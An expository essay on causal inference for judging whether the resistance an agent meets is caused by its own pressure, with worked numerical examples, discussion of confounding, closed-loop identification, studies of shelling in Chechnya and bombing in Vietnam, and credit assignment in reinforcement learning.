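# How an agent can tell whether the resistance it meets is caused by its own actions

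## What it means for resistance to be self-caused

An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. When an agent presses for control or results, it often gains at once and meets a reaction later. A firm that raises its prices earns more this month and loses customers over the following year. A government that tightens a rule sees compliance first and evasion afterwards. But conditions also change for unrelated reasons. Some of the firm's customers would have left anyway because a competitor opened across the road. When results fall, neither the agent nor anyone judging it can tell from the fall alone whether the agent's own actions caused it.

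Resistance here means any change in the environment that lowers the agent's results and might be a reaction to what the agent did, so it can include opposition that would have come anyway. Self-induced change is the part that would not have happened if the agent had acted differently. Researchers also call it endogenous, or performative, a word from the study of predictions that alter what they predict. Outside change, also called exogenous or intrinsic, would have happened whatever the agent did. An attribution is an estimate of how much of the observed resistance is self-induced.

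Resistance can be self-induced even when nobody is opposing the agent. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender whose software predicts that a borrower may default. The lender grants the loan at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely even if the borrower is doing her best to pay. The paper reserves the term "adversarial" for feedback loops in which the people affected act strategically.

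The question has come up about the conduct of the AI alignment field, which tries to make AI systems pursue the ends that people intend for them. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, and keeping research or model weights unreleased. He wrote that such conduct meets strong defences regardless of the stated reasons for it, and that the backlash has included public criticism of billionaire funding and the rise of an accelerationist movement for open-source AI. He also described a loop in which people who believe it is their job to ensure a good outcome try to control others, the attempt backfires, and they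 become more worried and seek still more control.

A reader who later reviewed the post thought it had little value for deciding what to do. The reader argued that the US electoral system was going to polarise AI safety as soon as the issue became politically prominent, and that a gentler strategy could not have done much about it. Ngo and this critic mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what would have happened under a different strategy. The post cannot settle that disagreement, because it lists cases of backlash without estimating how much would have arisen anyway. If the critic is right that prominence leads to polarisation, campaigners who make the issue more prominent still cause some of the polarisation themselves.

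### Two histories, one of them observed

Resistance is self-caused to the extent that it would have been smaller had the agent acted differently under the same outside conditions. The self-caused part is the difference between the resistance the agent met and the resistance it would have met in this counterfactual case.

Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. Each unit of study (a patient, a school, a market) has one outcome for every treatment it could receive, including the treatments it never gets. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the causal effect of a treatment on a unit as the unit's outcome under that treatment minus its outcome under another. The amount of resistance that pressure causes is therefore defined only relative to an alternative, such as no pressure, half as much, or last year's level. No one can observe both outcomes on the same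 unit, so no one can observe the effect. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

People get round the problem every day by making assumptions. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland identifies two assumptions behind such inferences. Temporal stability means that the response to an action does not depend on when one takes it. Causal transience means that trying one action does not change the response to the next. If the light had already been flickering for no apparent reason, the inference would fail. An agent that faces delayed resistance in changing conditions can rely on neither assumption, because the response varies over time and the agent's earlier actions are still taking effect.

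Holland's other solution is to assign the treatment at random across many units and average the results. This works well with patients. An agent with a single environment has only one unit, but it can observe that unit week after week.

### A numerical example

Take an agent that sets a level of pressure *a* between 0 and 10 each week. In week *t* its result is

result(t) = 10 + a(t) − R(t)

and the resistance R(t) is

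R(t) = 0.5·a(t−4) + 0.6·a(t−5) + 0.3·a(t−6) + u(t)

where u(t) is outside change. The agent knows its own pressure and its result, so it can work out R by subtraction. It does not see u, and it does not know the three coefficients.

The lag is the time between an action and the resistance it causes. In this example, it is four to six weeks. Suppose the agent raises its pressure by one unit in week 0 and keeps it there.

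| Week | Gain from the extra unit | Added resistance | Net change that week | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 each week | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 4.0 |
| 7 to 16 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 each week | 0.0 |

The extra unit brings an immediate gain of 1. If the agent keeps it up, it also brings a loss of 1.4 every week from week 6 on, for a net effect of −0.4 a week. An agent that reviews its policy after a month sees only the gain, and the running total does not turn negative until week 17.

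If the agent now holds its pressure at 8 while outside change stays at 3, resistance settles at 11.2 + 3 = 14.2 and the result at 3.8. How much of this resistance is self-induced depends on the baseline. It is 11.2 compared with no pressure, but only 4.2 compared with a steady pressure of 5.

The same numbers show why causal transience matters. If the agent cuts its pressure from 8 to 0, it loses the gain immediately while the old resistance keeps arriving, so its result falls from 3.8 to −4.2 for four weeks. The result doesn't reach 7, its long-run level under no pressure, until the sixth week after the cut. An agent that tried restraint for a month and compared the two results would wrongly conclude that restraint works much worse than pressure.

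*Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) adapts potential outcomes to a single unit followed over time. Part of the motivation came from a hedge fund that had been randomly assigning orders to human traders or computer algorithms and wanted to compare their costs. In this framework, the outcome in a given period depends on the whole path of treatments up to that period. With a yes-or-no treatment over three periods, there are eight possible paths and 14 potential outcomes, of which the experimenter sees three. An agent choosing between high and low pressure each week for 20 weeks has 1,048,576 possible paths and can observe the outcomes of only one.

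Two causal comparisons fit the example closely. The first, constant treatment against constant control, compares always pressing with never pressing. For pressure 10 against pressure 0, the difference after week 6 is 10 − 14 = −4 a week. The second, the lagged effect, is the change in today's outcome caused by changing the treatment in one past week, with everything before that week held fixed. *When do common time series estimands have nonparametric causal meaning?* (2019) shows that when outcomes are linear in the treatments, a lagged effect of this kind is a coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two treatment levels. For resistance in the example, those coefficients are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3.

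Holding the earlier weeks as they were limits the effect to the path actually taken. Bojinov and Shephard would need strong assumptions to estimate, from that one path, an effect averaged over all the paths the unit might have taken. This limit doesn't matter in the running example, because a given amount of pressure has the same effect whatever came before it. In real environments, the effect may depend on what came before.

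### Seeing pressure and setting it

Comparing the weeks of high and low pressure in an agent's own history can mislead it, because its reasons for pressing hard may have affected the resistance too. Judea Pearl's do-operator distinguishes observing an action from intervening to set it. As *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) explains the notation, P(Y | X = x) describes the outcome Y in cases where someone merely observes that X equals x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) describes it when an intervention from outside forces X to that value.

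In a causal model, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains that setting a variable means deleting its equation, writing the chosen value in its place, and removing the links from its former causes. The other equations stay the same. In Ngo's loop, earlier resistance raises worry, and worry raises pressure. Setting the pressure to 4 removes the link from worry to pressure but keeps any link from pressure to later resistance, which is the link under study.

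Seeing that X = 1 and setting X to 1 can lead to very different predictions about Y. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a nearly minimal example, in which X and Y each copy a common cause U, and X has no effect on Y. Whenever an observer sees X = 1, Y is also 1, but if someone sets X to 1, Y is 1 only as often as U is. Suppose X is high pressure, Y is resistance, and U is a scandal that breaks in one week out of five. Every high-pressure week on record then has resistance, yet an agent that pressed hard every week would meet resistance in only a fifth of them, the same as if it never pressed. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) adds that the gap between the observational and interventional distributions can be arbitrarily large even when the intervention is arbitrarily small.

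The do-operator lets the agent state its question precisely, but it does not supply the causal model needed to answer it. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* points out that two different models can generate the same observed data but predict different effects from an intervention. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, Imbens (2019) makes a related complaint about causal graphs, the diagrams used with the do-operator, which is that people must already be able to say how the world works before the method can give them answers.

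Imbens also reviews the "ladder" of causal questions from Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*. For the agent, association concerns what usually accompanies high pressure, and intervention concerns what would follow if it set its pressure to 4 from now on. A counterfactual question concerns how much resistance there would have been last month at a pressure of 4, given everything that did happen. Attributing past resistance is a counterfactual problem, and the do-operator is not enough to solve it. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) notes that the operator compares the distributions of outcomes under different interventions but cannot represent how the two outcomes are related in a single case. Imbens writes that, for this reason, the data usually confine the answer to a range. The running example has an exact answer because it makes a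 generous assumption about the environment, that the same u enters both histories and so cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

### Three questions that need different evidence

To tell whether it causes any of the resistance, the agent needs only a reliable sign that resistance would have differed under some other course of action. Bojinov and Shephard offer an exact test of the hypothesis that the agent's actions have no effect. The test requires the agent to have randomised its actions, but it doesn't require a model of the environment. An agent that learns it causes some of the resistance still knows little about what to do next.

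To tell how much resistance its action causes, the agent needs a stated alternative to compare the action with, and the effect at every lag that matters. An agent that measured only the four-week effect in the example would estimate the loss from a unit of pressure at 0.5 and the net benefit at +0.5. Adding the five-week effect turns the benefit into −0.1, and the six-week effect brings it to −0.4, so leaving out the later effects changes the sign of the answer as well as its size.

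A strategy is self-defeating if keeping it up leaves the agent with less of what it seeks than an available alternative would, because of the resistance the strategy causes. Showing this requires evidence of both the gains from pressure and the resistance over a long enough period, as well as an alternative the agent could really adopt. A fall in results since last year is not enough, since outside changes might have caused it. A strategy is also not self-defeating if it does worse than the alternative only because applying pressure takes a lot of resources.

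A strategy can provoke most of the resistance it meets and still leave the agent better off. If the three coefficients are changed to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so that they sum to 0.6, while pressure stays at 8 and outside change at 3, resistance is 7.8. The agent has caused 4.8 of that, about 62%, yet its result is 10.2, against 7 with no pressure. With the original coefficients and outside change raised to 30, the agent causes only 11.2 of the 41.2, about 27%, but ends up 3.2 a week worse off than if it had not pressed at all. In this model, pressure helps the agent only if the coefficients sum to less than 1. Outside change, u, affects the share of resistance that is self-induced but not whether pressure helps.

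An agent that has just met resistance is likely to ask why it happened. Imbens, following earlier work with Andrew Gelman, calls this a reverse causal question and notes that the causal literature has focused much more on forward questions, which ask about the effect of a particular manipulation. "Why did opposition rise this spring?" may have many good answers, while the forward question "How much lower would opposition have been if the agent had applied half the pressure?" has only one, even if nobody can find it.

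### Lag, diffuse sources and confounding

Three common features of the agent's situation make that answer hard to find. The most familiar is lag. A landlord raises the rent in spring, and the tenants move out when their leases end in autumn. By then, the landlord may blame the new boiler. In the running example, resistance in any week reflects decisions made four to six weeks earlier.

Resistance can also come from many small sources, none of them clearly marked as a reaction. Pagan and colleagues cite speech-recognition products that work worse for non-native speakers, who may stop using them. They note that the loss may be hard to detect, because the system then receives data only from the people who stayed. The agent in the example is in a similar position when it sees only a single total, R, which combines its own three contributions with everything else.

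Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the agent's actions and the resistance, so that the correlation between them misstates the effect of the actions. For example, a manager hears that a rival firm is opening nearby and tightens supervision to keep output up. Several employees leave in the following months. The supervision may have driven them out, or the rival may have hired them and would have done so anyway. Supervision and departures rise together in the manager's records in either case.

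## What past records can show, and how they mislead

Many agents react to their surroundings as the manager did. Some press harder when they run into trouble, and others wait for calm before pressing. The running example shows how much either habit can distort the record.

### How an agent's reactions spoil its data

To set lag aside for the moment, suppose the agent holds its pressure steady for several months at a time. It ignores the first six weeks of each period, by the end of which all the delayed resistance has arrived, and records the average for the rest. The three coefficients add up to 1.4, so in each period

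R = 1.4a + u

The agent cannot measure u, but it may react to signs of it, such as a rumour about a competitor. Leaving out a constant that makes no difference to the argument, suppose it sets its pressure by the rule

a = k·u + e

Here k is the strength of the agent's reaction to outside conditions, and e is everything else that affects how much pressure the agent applies, such as a budget deadline or an illness in the office. We assume that e is unrelated to u.

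An analyst who has only the record of a and R will probably fit a regression line, the straight line that best predicts R from a. Its slope is the covariance of a and R (how far they move together) divided by the variance of a (how much a moves). Substituting 1.4a + u for R gives

slope = 1.4 + Cov(a, u) / Var(a)

The covariance of a and u is k·Var(u), and the variance of a is k²·Var(u) + Var(e), so

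slope = 1.4 + k·Var(u) / (k²·Var(u) + Var(e))

The second term is the confounding bias. If outside conditions vary, it is zero only when k is zero. The table shows three agents with Var(u) = 4 and Var(e) = 1. The last column is 1 minus the slope, because each unit of pressure also brings the agent a gain of 1.

| Agent's habit | k | Slope in the record | Apparent weekly gain per unit of pressure |
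|---|---|---|---|
| Presses harder in bad times | 0.5 | 2.4 | −1.4 |
| Ignores outside conditions | 0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Presses harder in good times | −0.5 | 0.4 | +0.6 |

The agent that presses harder in bad times blames itself too much. It correctly concludes that pressure does more harm than good, but it overestimates the net loss by a full point. The agent that presses harder in good times makes a worse mistake. It applies high pressure when things are already peaceful, so it credits the pressure for the peace and concludes that a losing strategy works. Even a weak reaction to conditions can cause this, since with these variances any k between about −0.1 and −2.4 turns the loss into an apparent gain.

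A longer record doesn't help, because the estimate converges on 2.4 or 0.4 instead of the true 1.4. Checking how well the line fits doesn't help either. When k is −0.5, the wrong slope of 0.4 leaves an unexplained variance of 2, while the true coefficient of 1.4 leaves 4. The wrong slope fits better because pressure is correlated with the hidden u, so the slope also captures part of u's effect. This improves forecasts of resistance, but only while the agent keeps its habit.

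The stray variation in e reduces the error in the slope. If Var(e) were 16 instead of 1, the slope for k = 0.5 would be about 1.5. If Var(e) is zero, pressure follows outside conditions exactly, and every point in the record for k = 0.5 lies on the line R = 3.4a. The same line would appear if pressure caused all of the resistance, at 3.4 per unit, or if it caused none. Even if the agent knows its own rule, say half a unit of extra pressure for every rumour it hears, it can't work out the effect of pressure unless it also knows how much resistance each rumour would have brought anyway.

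### Adjusting for what the agent reacted to

One remedy is to record the outside factors and compare periods when they were the same. The manager could compare tightly and loosely supervised months in which the rival was open. The comparison is sound if her records include every factor that affected both supervision and departures, and if supervision still varied while those factors stayed the same.

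An agent cannot tell from the records alone whether they include every such factor. Suppose that u in the running example is the sum of two independent parts, a recorded one with a variance of 3 and an unrecorded one with a variance of 1, and that the agent reacts to both with k = 0.5. Adjusting for the recorded part lowers the slope from 2.4 to 1.8, which leaves 40% of the bias even though the recorded part accounts for three quarters of the variance of u.

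Adjusting for the wrong factor can make the estimate worse. Suppose that three quarters of the variance of e comes from the budget calendar, which affects resistance only by changing the agent's pressure. An analyst who compares periods at the same point in the calendar removes most of the harmless variation in pressure but keeps all the variation that follows u, so the slope rises from 2.4 to 3.0. Choosing the right factors therefore requires knowing why the agent acted as it did, and an agent with a wrong model of itself will choose badly.

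### When earlier pressure has changed the confounder

An agent's earlier actions cause some of the conditions it reacts to. Suppose pressure on staff leads to complaints, and managers respond with more pressure. The complaints also lead to resignations later. An analyst who ignores complaints will confuse the effect of the pressure with the effect of the complaints that prompted it. If the analyst instead compares only branches with the same level of complaints, the comparison will miss part of the effect, because pressure causes resignations partly by increasing complaints.

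The epidemiologist James Robins developed methods for this problem, which is common in medicine, where doctors choose treatments partly on the basis of test results that earlier treatment has changed. One method is the marginal structural model, which describes how the average outcome depends on a whole course of action. To estimate it, the analyst weights each history by one divided by the probability that the agent would act as it did, given everything that had happened before each action. Histories in which the agent did something unusual for the circumstances therefore count for more.

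Suppose a company has 800 branches. In the first month, managers at 400 randomly chosen branches press their staff. Complaints rise in 300 of these branches and in 100 of the other 400. In the second month, managers press in three quarters of the branches where complaints rose and in one quarter of the rest. At each branch, 10 people then resign if complaints rose, plus 2 more if the manager pressed in the second month. If every manager pressed in both months, complaints would rise in 75% of branches and an average of 9.5 people per branch would resign. If no manager ever pressed, the average would be 2.5. Steady pressure therefore causes an average of 7 resignations per branch.

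| Branches that pressed in | Complaints rose | Number | Resignations in each | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both months | Yes | 225 | 12 | 4/3 | 300 |
| Both months | No | 25 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Neither month | Yes | 25 | 10 | 4 | 100 |
| Neither month | No | 225 | 0 | 4/3 | 300 |

A plain comparison of branches that pressed in both months with branches that pressed in neither gives averages of 11 and 1, a difference of 10. Comparing branches with the same complaints gives a difference of only 2. The weighted averages are 9.5 and 2.5, and their difference is the correct 7. (The weights here leave out the first month, when every branch had the same chance of pressing.)

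The method works only if the records include everything the managers reacted to and the analyst gets the probabilities right. Each choice must also have had some chance of happening in every situation. If managers always pressed after complaints, the third row of the table would be empty, and no weight could make up for that. Long histories make this condition hard to meet. The earlier 20-week example has about a million possible paths, so the record almost certainly doesn't contain the path of interest. Analysts then have to assume a simple formula, for example that resistance depends only on total past pressure. A single agent must also treat separate stretches of its own past as if they were separate branches.

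### Records from a system under feedback

Engineers face a similar problem whenever a controller is running. A thermostat changes the heating in response to the temperature, so a record of the two reflects the thermostat's rule as well as the physics of the house. Engineers call this a closed loop, and they call estimating a system's response from records "identification". Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, explain that engineers often have to do identification with the loop closed, because switching off a factory's controller may be dangerous or interrupt production, and in economic and biological systems the feedback may be impossible to remove.

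Gustavsson and colleagues give the example of a system whose output depends on its previous output, its previous input and noise, while the controller sets the input to a fixed multiple of the current output. With invented numbers, suppose half of this week's resistance carries over to next week, each unit of pressure adds 0.3, and the agent sets its pressure equal to the current resistance. Next week's resistance is then 0.8 of this week's, plus noise. The record fits equally well if 0.8 carries over and pressure does nothing, or if 0.2 carries over and each unit of pressure adds 0.6. They note that knowing the controller's rule does not help. If the agent knew either the carry-over or the effect of pressure, it could work out the other.

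Switching between two rules also solves the problem. If the agent spends part of its time setting pressure at half the current resistance, next week's resistance in that stretch is 0.65 of this week's. Only a carry-over of 0.5 and an effect of 0.3 fit both stretches. Switching also works in the running example when Var(e) is zero. If the agent doubles its reaction from k = 0.5 to k = 1, the line changes from R = 3.4a to R = 2.4a, and the two lines together imply a coefficient of 1.4. Both calculations depend on the environment behaving the same way before and after the switch. If the agent switched because conditions had changed, the confounding returns, which is one reason to vary pressure at random instead.

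Some correlation-based methods don't assume that inputs come before the outputs they cause. When applied to a closed loop, they can return the inverse of the controller's own rule. For example, an agent that always sets its pressure at half the current resistance would find that resistance is twice its pressure, and would mistake its own rule for a fact about the environment.

Feedback doesn't always ruin the data. Gustavsson and colleagues show that choosing the model with the best one-step-ahead predictions gives correct estimates in a number of feedback cases, and that these estimates aren't necessarily less accurate than those made without feedback. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derives the exact conditions for identifying a system with one input, one output and a fixed, noise-free linear controller. But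 an analyst generally can't confirm from the record that these conditions held, because that depends on how complex the true system is. An analyst who used the wrong method or model can try another on the same data, but if the agent's behaviour made the data uninformative, someone has to collect new data.

### Accidents that move pressure

Past records sometimes contain a natural experiment, in which an accident or arbitrary rule changes an agent's actions for reasons unrelated to the resistance it faces. This change is an observable part of e in the derivation above. Suppose a clerical error raises the agent's pressure by 0.5 on average in the periods it affects, and resistance in those periods is 0.7 higher than in others. The effect of pressure is then 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 per unit, whatever the agent's k. Statisticians call the clerical error an instrument. It must be unrelated to outside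 conditions and affect resistance only by changing the agent's pressure.

War is a hard case for these methods, because armies direct force at places where they expect trouble. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, cites a review that lists at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which violence against whole communities provoked more insurgency. He argues that much of this evidence lacks a proper comparison. For instance, researchers interview people who joined the rebels after an atrocity, but not those who considered joining and stayed at home.

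Lyall's example is Liakhovo, a Russian village under German occupation in the Second World War. German soldiers razed it after partisans destroyed a German convoy, and the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. Lyall cites the historian Alexander Hill's explanation that existing bands had split in half because German violence had made it too dangerous to gather in large groups. The increase could therefore easily be mistaken for backlash. Hill concluded that repression held down partisan violence in the region until autumn 1943, when the war was turning against Germany.

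### Russian shelling in Chechnya

Lyall studied 159 artillery strikes on populated places in Chechnya between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes came from two Russian bases, killed at least 265 people and wounded 368. They hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range.

Lyall argues that the choice of which villages to shell was close to random. One base, which accounted for 71% of the shelling, practised "harassment and interdiction" fire, a Soviet and Russian routine of firing at random intervals without evidence of enemy movement. He attributes most of the shelling from the other base to drunkenness and accidents, citing prosecutions of soldiers and the testimony of officers and villagers. A village's population, poverty or altitude was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether it would be shelled.

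The Russians might still have had private information about which villages were dangerous. For each strike, Lyall therefore paired the shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled, matching them on eight characteristics as well as on rebel attacks and Russian sweep operations in the previous 90 days. He then compared how the number of attacks changed in the two villages. This technique, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend they share.

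In the shelled villages, the average number of insurgent attacks fell from 2.11 in the 90 days before a strike to 1.50 in the 90 days after it. In the comparison villages, it fell from 2.15 to 2.05. Lyall attributes the larger drop in the shelled villages, a difference of about half an attack per village or 24%, to the shelling. In terms of the running example, the coefficient he found is negative, meaning more pressure led to less resistance. He suggests that shelling may disrupt the insurgents' supplies, or lead villagers to blame them for drawing fire and demand that they stop.

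He also checked whether the rebels had moved to neighbouring villages. Attacks fell by about 7% in villages neighbouring the shelled ones and by about 6% in villages neighbouring the comparison ones, a difference too small to count as evidence of an effect.

Some critics doubt that the shelling was random, including a writer on the blog Duck of Minerva who questioned whether harassment and interdiction fire is random in practice. An earlier version of Lyall's paper had the subtitle "Evidence from a Natural Experiment", but Lyall concedes in a note to the published article that matching takes the design outside that framework. The result therefore depends partly on the same assumption as any other adjustment, that no unrecorded factor affected both the shelling and the attacks. The close match on earlier attacks makes a large error of this kind less likely, but Russian intelligence about future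 attacks could still have influenced the shelling.

The more serious objection is that the comparison cannot detect reactions shared by both groups of villages. If news of the shelling angered people all over Chechnya, attacks would rise in shelled and comparison villages alike, and subtracting one change from the other would remove the shared increase. Lyall's check on neighbours has the same weakness, because it also compares one set of Chechen villages with another. His study measures the effect of hitting one village rather than another during a war in which shelling was already common, not the effect of having a policy of shelling.

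Lyall's finding is also limited to 90 days, and he warns against extending it further or to the outcome of the war. He tested for delayed revenge by timing the first attack after each strike, and found that the chance of one was highest in the first two weeks and declined after that. This is evidence against a delayed first attack, but not much evidence about recruitment over the following years. *Random or Retributive?* makes a similar point using ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages. It accepts that violence reduced insurgent activity in the targeted places in the short term, but argues that this doesn't make the violence effective.

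### American bombing in Vietnam

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) uses accidental variation created by a rounding rule. From 1969, American advisers in South Vietnam answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A computer turned the answers into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number, and combined the rounded scores into a single grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). A score of 4.4999 became a 4, while 4.5001 became a 5, so two almost identical hamlets could receive different grades. Planners who allocated air strikes saw the grade but not the unrounded scores.

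The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin reconstructed them from data tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM, and from probability tables in uncatalogued documents at an army base. They then compared hamlets just below a threshold with those just above it, in a sample of about 12,200.

Falling just below a threshold increased the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, from an average of 28%. Before the computer assigned the grades, hamlets on either side of a threshold had been similar in how often they came under fire and in almost everything else on record. In the 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated grades but nobody passed them on to planners, falling below a threshold had no effect on bombing. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that the grades directly changed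 where ground troops operated, which supports the assumption that the grades affected the insurgency only through bombing.

In this study, bombing increased resistance. Compared with no strikes, the average level of bombing over the rest of the American war raised the probability that a village had an active guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, and the sample average was 38%. Squad members came from the village, so the increase can't simply reflect fighters moving in from elsewhere. Bombing also made the local government 25 percentage points less likely to collect taxes systematically.

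It also set off a loop in which bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and brought more bombing. An air force that relied on these grades would have seen the trouble it had caused as a reason to continue. In the derivation above, such an air force is an agent with a positive k whose earlier pressure has changed the conditions it reacts to.

The main limitation is that the estimate applies only to places that planners bombed because of their grade. Where planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it regardless of its grade, so those strikes don't affect the estimate. Dell and Querubin say that their findings apply to bombing with relatively limited intelligence. Well-aimed strikes might have had a different effect.

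The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. Over the rest of the war, falling below a threshold changed the share of months with strikes by only 4.4 percentage points. To estimate the effect of going from no bombing to the average of strikes in 26% of months, Dell and Querubin multiplied the observed difference by about six, which assumes that every additional strike does the same harm. The 95% interval for the guerrilla-squad estimate is also wide, from roughly 5 to 49 points.

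Ordinary regressions on the same records gave similar answers, but this doesn't show that regression was a sound method. Dell and Querubin suggest that two errors may have cancelled out. Armies bomb places where insurgency is already growing, which makes bombing look more harmful than it is, while mistakes in the bombing data make its effect look smaller. The regressions may also have given a biased estimate for a wider group of hamlets, where the true effect was different. Nobody could have known that the regression result was close without the rounding rule.

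They also criticize an earlier study of the same war by Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, who used insurgent activity in July and August 1969 as an instrument for bombing that September. Places with strong insurgencies in August would probably have had strong insurgencies in the autumn even without bombs, so the instrument is likely to affect the outcome other than through bombing.

### Why the two studies disagree

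Timing could explain part of the difference, since Lyall followed villages for 90 days, while most of the Vietnamese estimates cover the period until the American withdrawal. But it can't explain all of it, because Dell and Querubin found harm by the next quarter, when average bombing made a hamlet 19 percentage points less likely to belong to the more secure of two groups.

The two studies also measured different things. Lyall counted attacks, whereas the clearest results from Vietnam concern guerrilla presence and weak local government. Dell and Querubin did estimate that bombing raised the monthly probability of an attack by 9 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. An insurgency could gain members while making fewer attacks for a time. If that happened in Chechnya, Lyall's result would be correct but misleading about whether resistance was growing.

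The insurgents also differed. Lyall expects shelling to work best against groups that have no outside support and depend on local people. By 2005, only 500 to 750 of the original 10,000 to 12,000 fighters were still active in Chechnya. The Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, had political branches in many villages, and many people saw them as heirs to the struggle against French rule.

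Villagers in the two wars may also have understood the violence differently. Siroky distinguishes random violence from retaliation. By Lyall's account, the shelling in Chechnya was largely random, whereas American leaflets warned Vietnamese villagers that bombs would fall on places that helped the Viet Cong. Such a threat can deter people only if they are able to comply, and unarmed villagers had little chance of driving out armed guerrillas.

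The amount of force already in use may also matter. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes Zhukov's research on Chechnya, which compared government and rebel violence by month and area from 2000 to 2012. The research suggests that a government does worst when it uses some repression but not enough, because this angers the population and leaves the rebels able to fight back. If so, one more strike could increase or reduce rebel violence depending on how many came before, and no single coefficient such as 1.4 could describe its effect. However, governments choose how much violence to use partly in response to rebels, so the confounding described above could affect these records too.

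Chechnya and Vietnam differ in all of these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Even within the same study, results can differ between countries. Dell and Querubin cite work by Condra and colleagues, which found that civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgent forces were associated with more insurgent violence afterwards in Afghanistan but not in Iraq.

This evidence shows that force can increase or reduce resistance, and that an agent can't safely apply an estimate from somebody else's conflict to its own. A fall in attacks also doesn't settle whether a strategy defeats itself, since that depends on how many attacks there would have been under a different strategy. Lyall points out that the Russian army never tried to win over the population, which might have reduced attacks further.

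Dell and Querubin made a partial comparison of this kind, using hamlets near the boundary between two military regions. In one region the US Army relied on heavy firepower, while in the other the Marines put small units into villages and ran development projects. Hamlets just inside the Marine region suffered fewer attacks, and their residents viewed the Americans and the South Vietnamese government more favourably. Other differences between the two services may have contributed to these results. The comparison also doesn't show whether the Marines' approach did better than staying out of the country, because US forces intervened on both sides of the boundary.

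## Connecting late resistance to earlier actions

Lyall, and Dell and Querubin, each started with a known action, an air or artillery strike, and traced its effects forward. An agent in the middle of its work usually has to work backward from an outcome. Its results fall this week, and any of its decisions over the past few months might be responsible. Working out which earlier actions contributed to a later outcome, and by how much, is called credit assignment. Much of the research on it comes from reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In the running example, the reward is the weekly result.

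### Crediting everything that follows

The simplest learning rule adds up all the rewards that come after an action, and makes the action more likely in future if the total was higher than usual. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) points out that this treats whatever follows an action as its result. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares the rule to giving a chief executive a share of each quarter's profit regardless of what produced it. Some of the payments will be undeserved, but over enough quarters the errors should cancel out.

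Unrelated events cancel out only if the agent's actions are unrelated to outside conditions. The records in the previous section were misleading because pressure followed u. If the agent instead varies its pressure at random, unrelated events are as likely to follow high pressure as low, so they add noise to the comparison but don't bias it.

Noise can still hide the effect. Suppose u varies independently from week to week with a variance of 4, and the agent wants to know how one extra unit of pressure in a single week changes its results. It has to add up seven weeks of results, because the last of the resistance arrives in week 6. Outside change over seven weeks has a variance of 28, or a standard deviation of about 5.3, while the effect is −0.4. For the effect to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about 1,400 trials with the extra unit and 1,400 without, which would take about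 377 years if run one after another. A better design could let the trials overlap, but longer delays would still add noise. If the agent had to add up 52 weeks of results to catch the same resistance, it would need about 10,400 trials of each kind.

The usual way to reduce the noise is to train a critic, a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come. If the estimate drops after an action, the agent counts the action as bad without waiting for the rewards. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) warns that a critic may stay permanently wrong if its inputs leave out something that matters. Suppose the critic in the running example receives only the current resistance. After the agent raises its pressure in week 0, resistance stays the same for three more weeks, and so does the critic's estimate. In week 4 resistance rises, the estimate falls, and the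 agent blames what it did in week 3. A critic that also received the last six weeks of pressure could avoid this mistake.

Many algorithms also give more credit to recent actions. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, calls this assumption naive, since time is an imperfect guide to relevance when outcomes come late. For example, a rule that cut the credit by a fifth for each week further back would assign 59% of the blame for this week's resistance to the latest four weeks of pressure, which caused none of it, and only 20% to the three weeks that caused it.

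### What discounting hides

Most reinforcement learning agents also discount the future. They multiply a reward that is n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. This can hide a self-defeating strategy even from an agent that knows exactly which actions caused which resistance. In the running example, the discounted value of one unit of pressure applied for a single week is

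value = 1 − 0.5γ⁴ − 0.6γ⁵ − 0.3γ⁶

| Weekly discount factor | Discounted cost of the resistance | Value of one unit of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.84 | +0.16 |
| 0.93 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| 0.95 | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| 1.00 | 1.40 | −0.40 |

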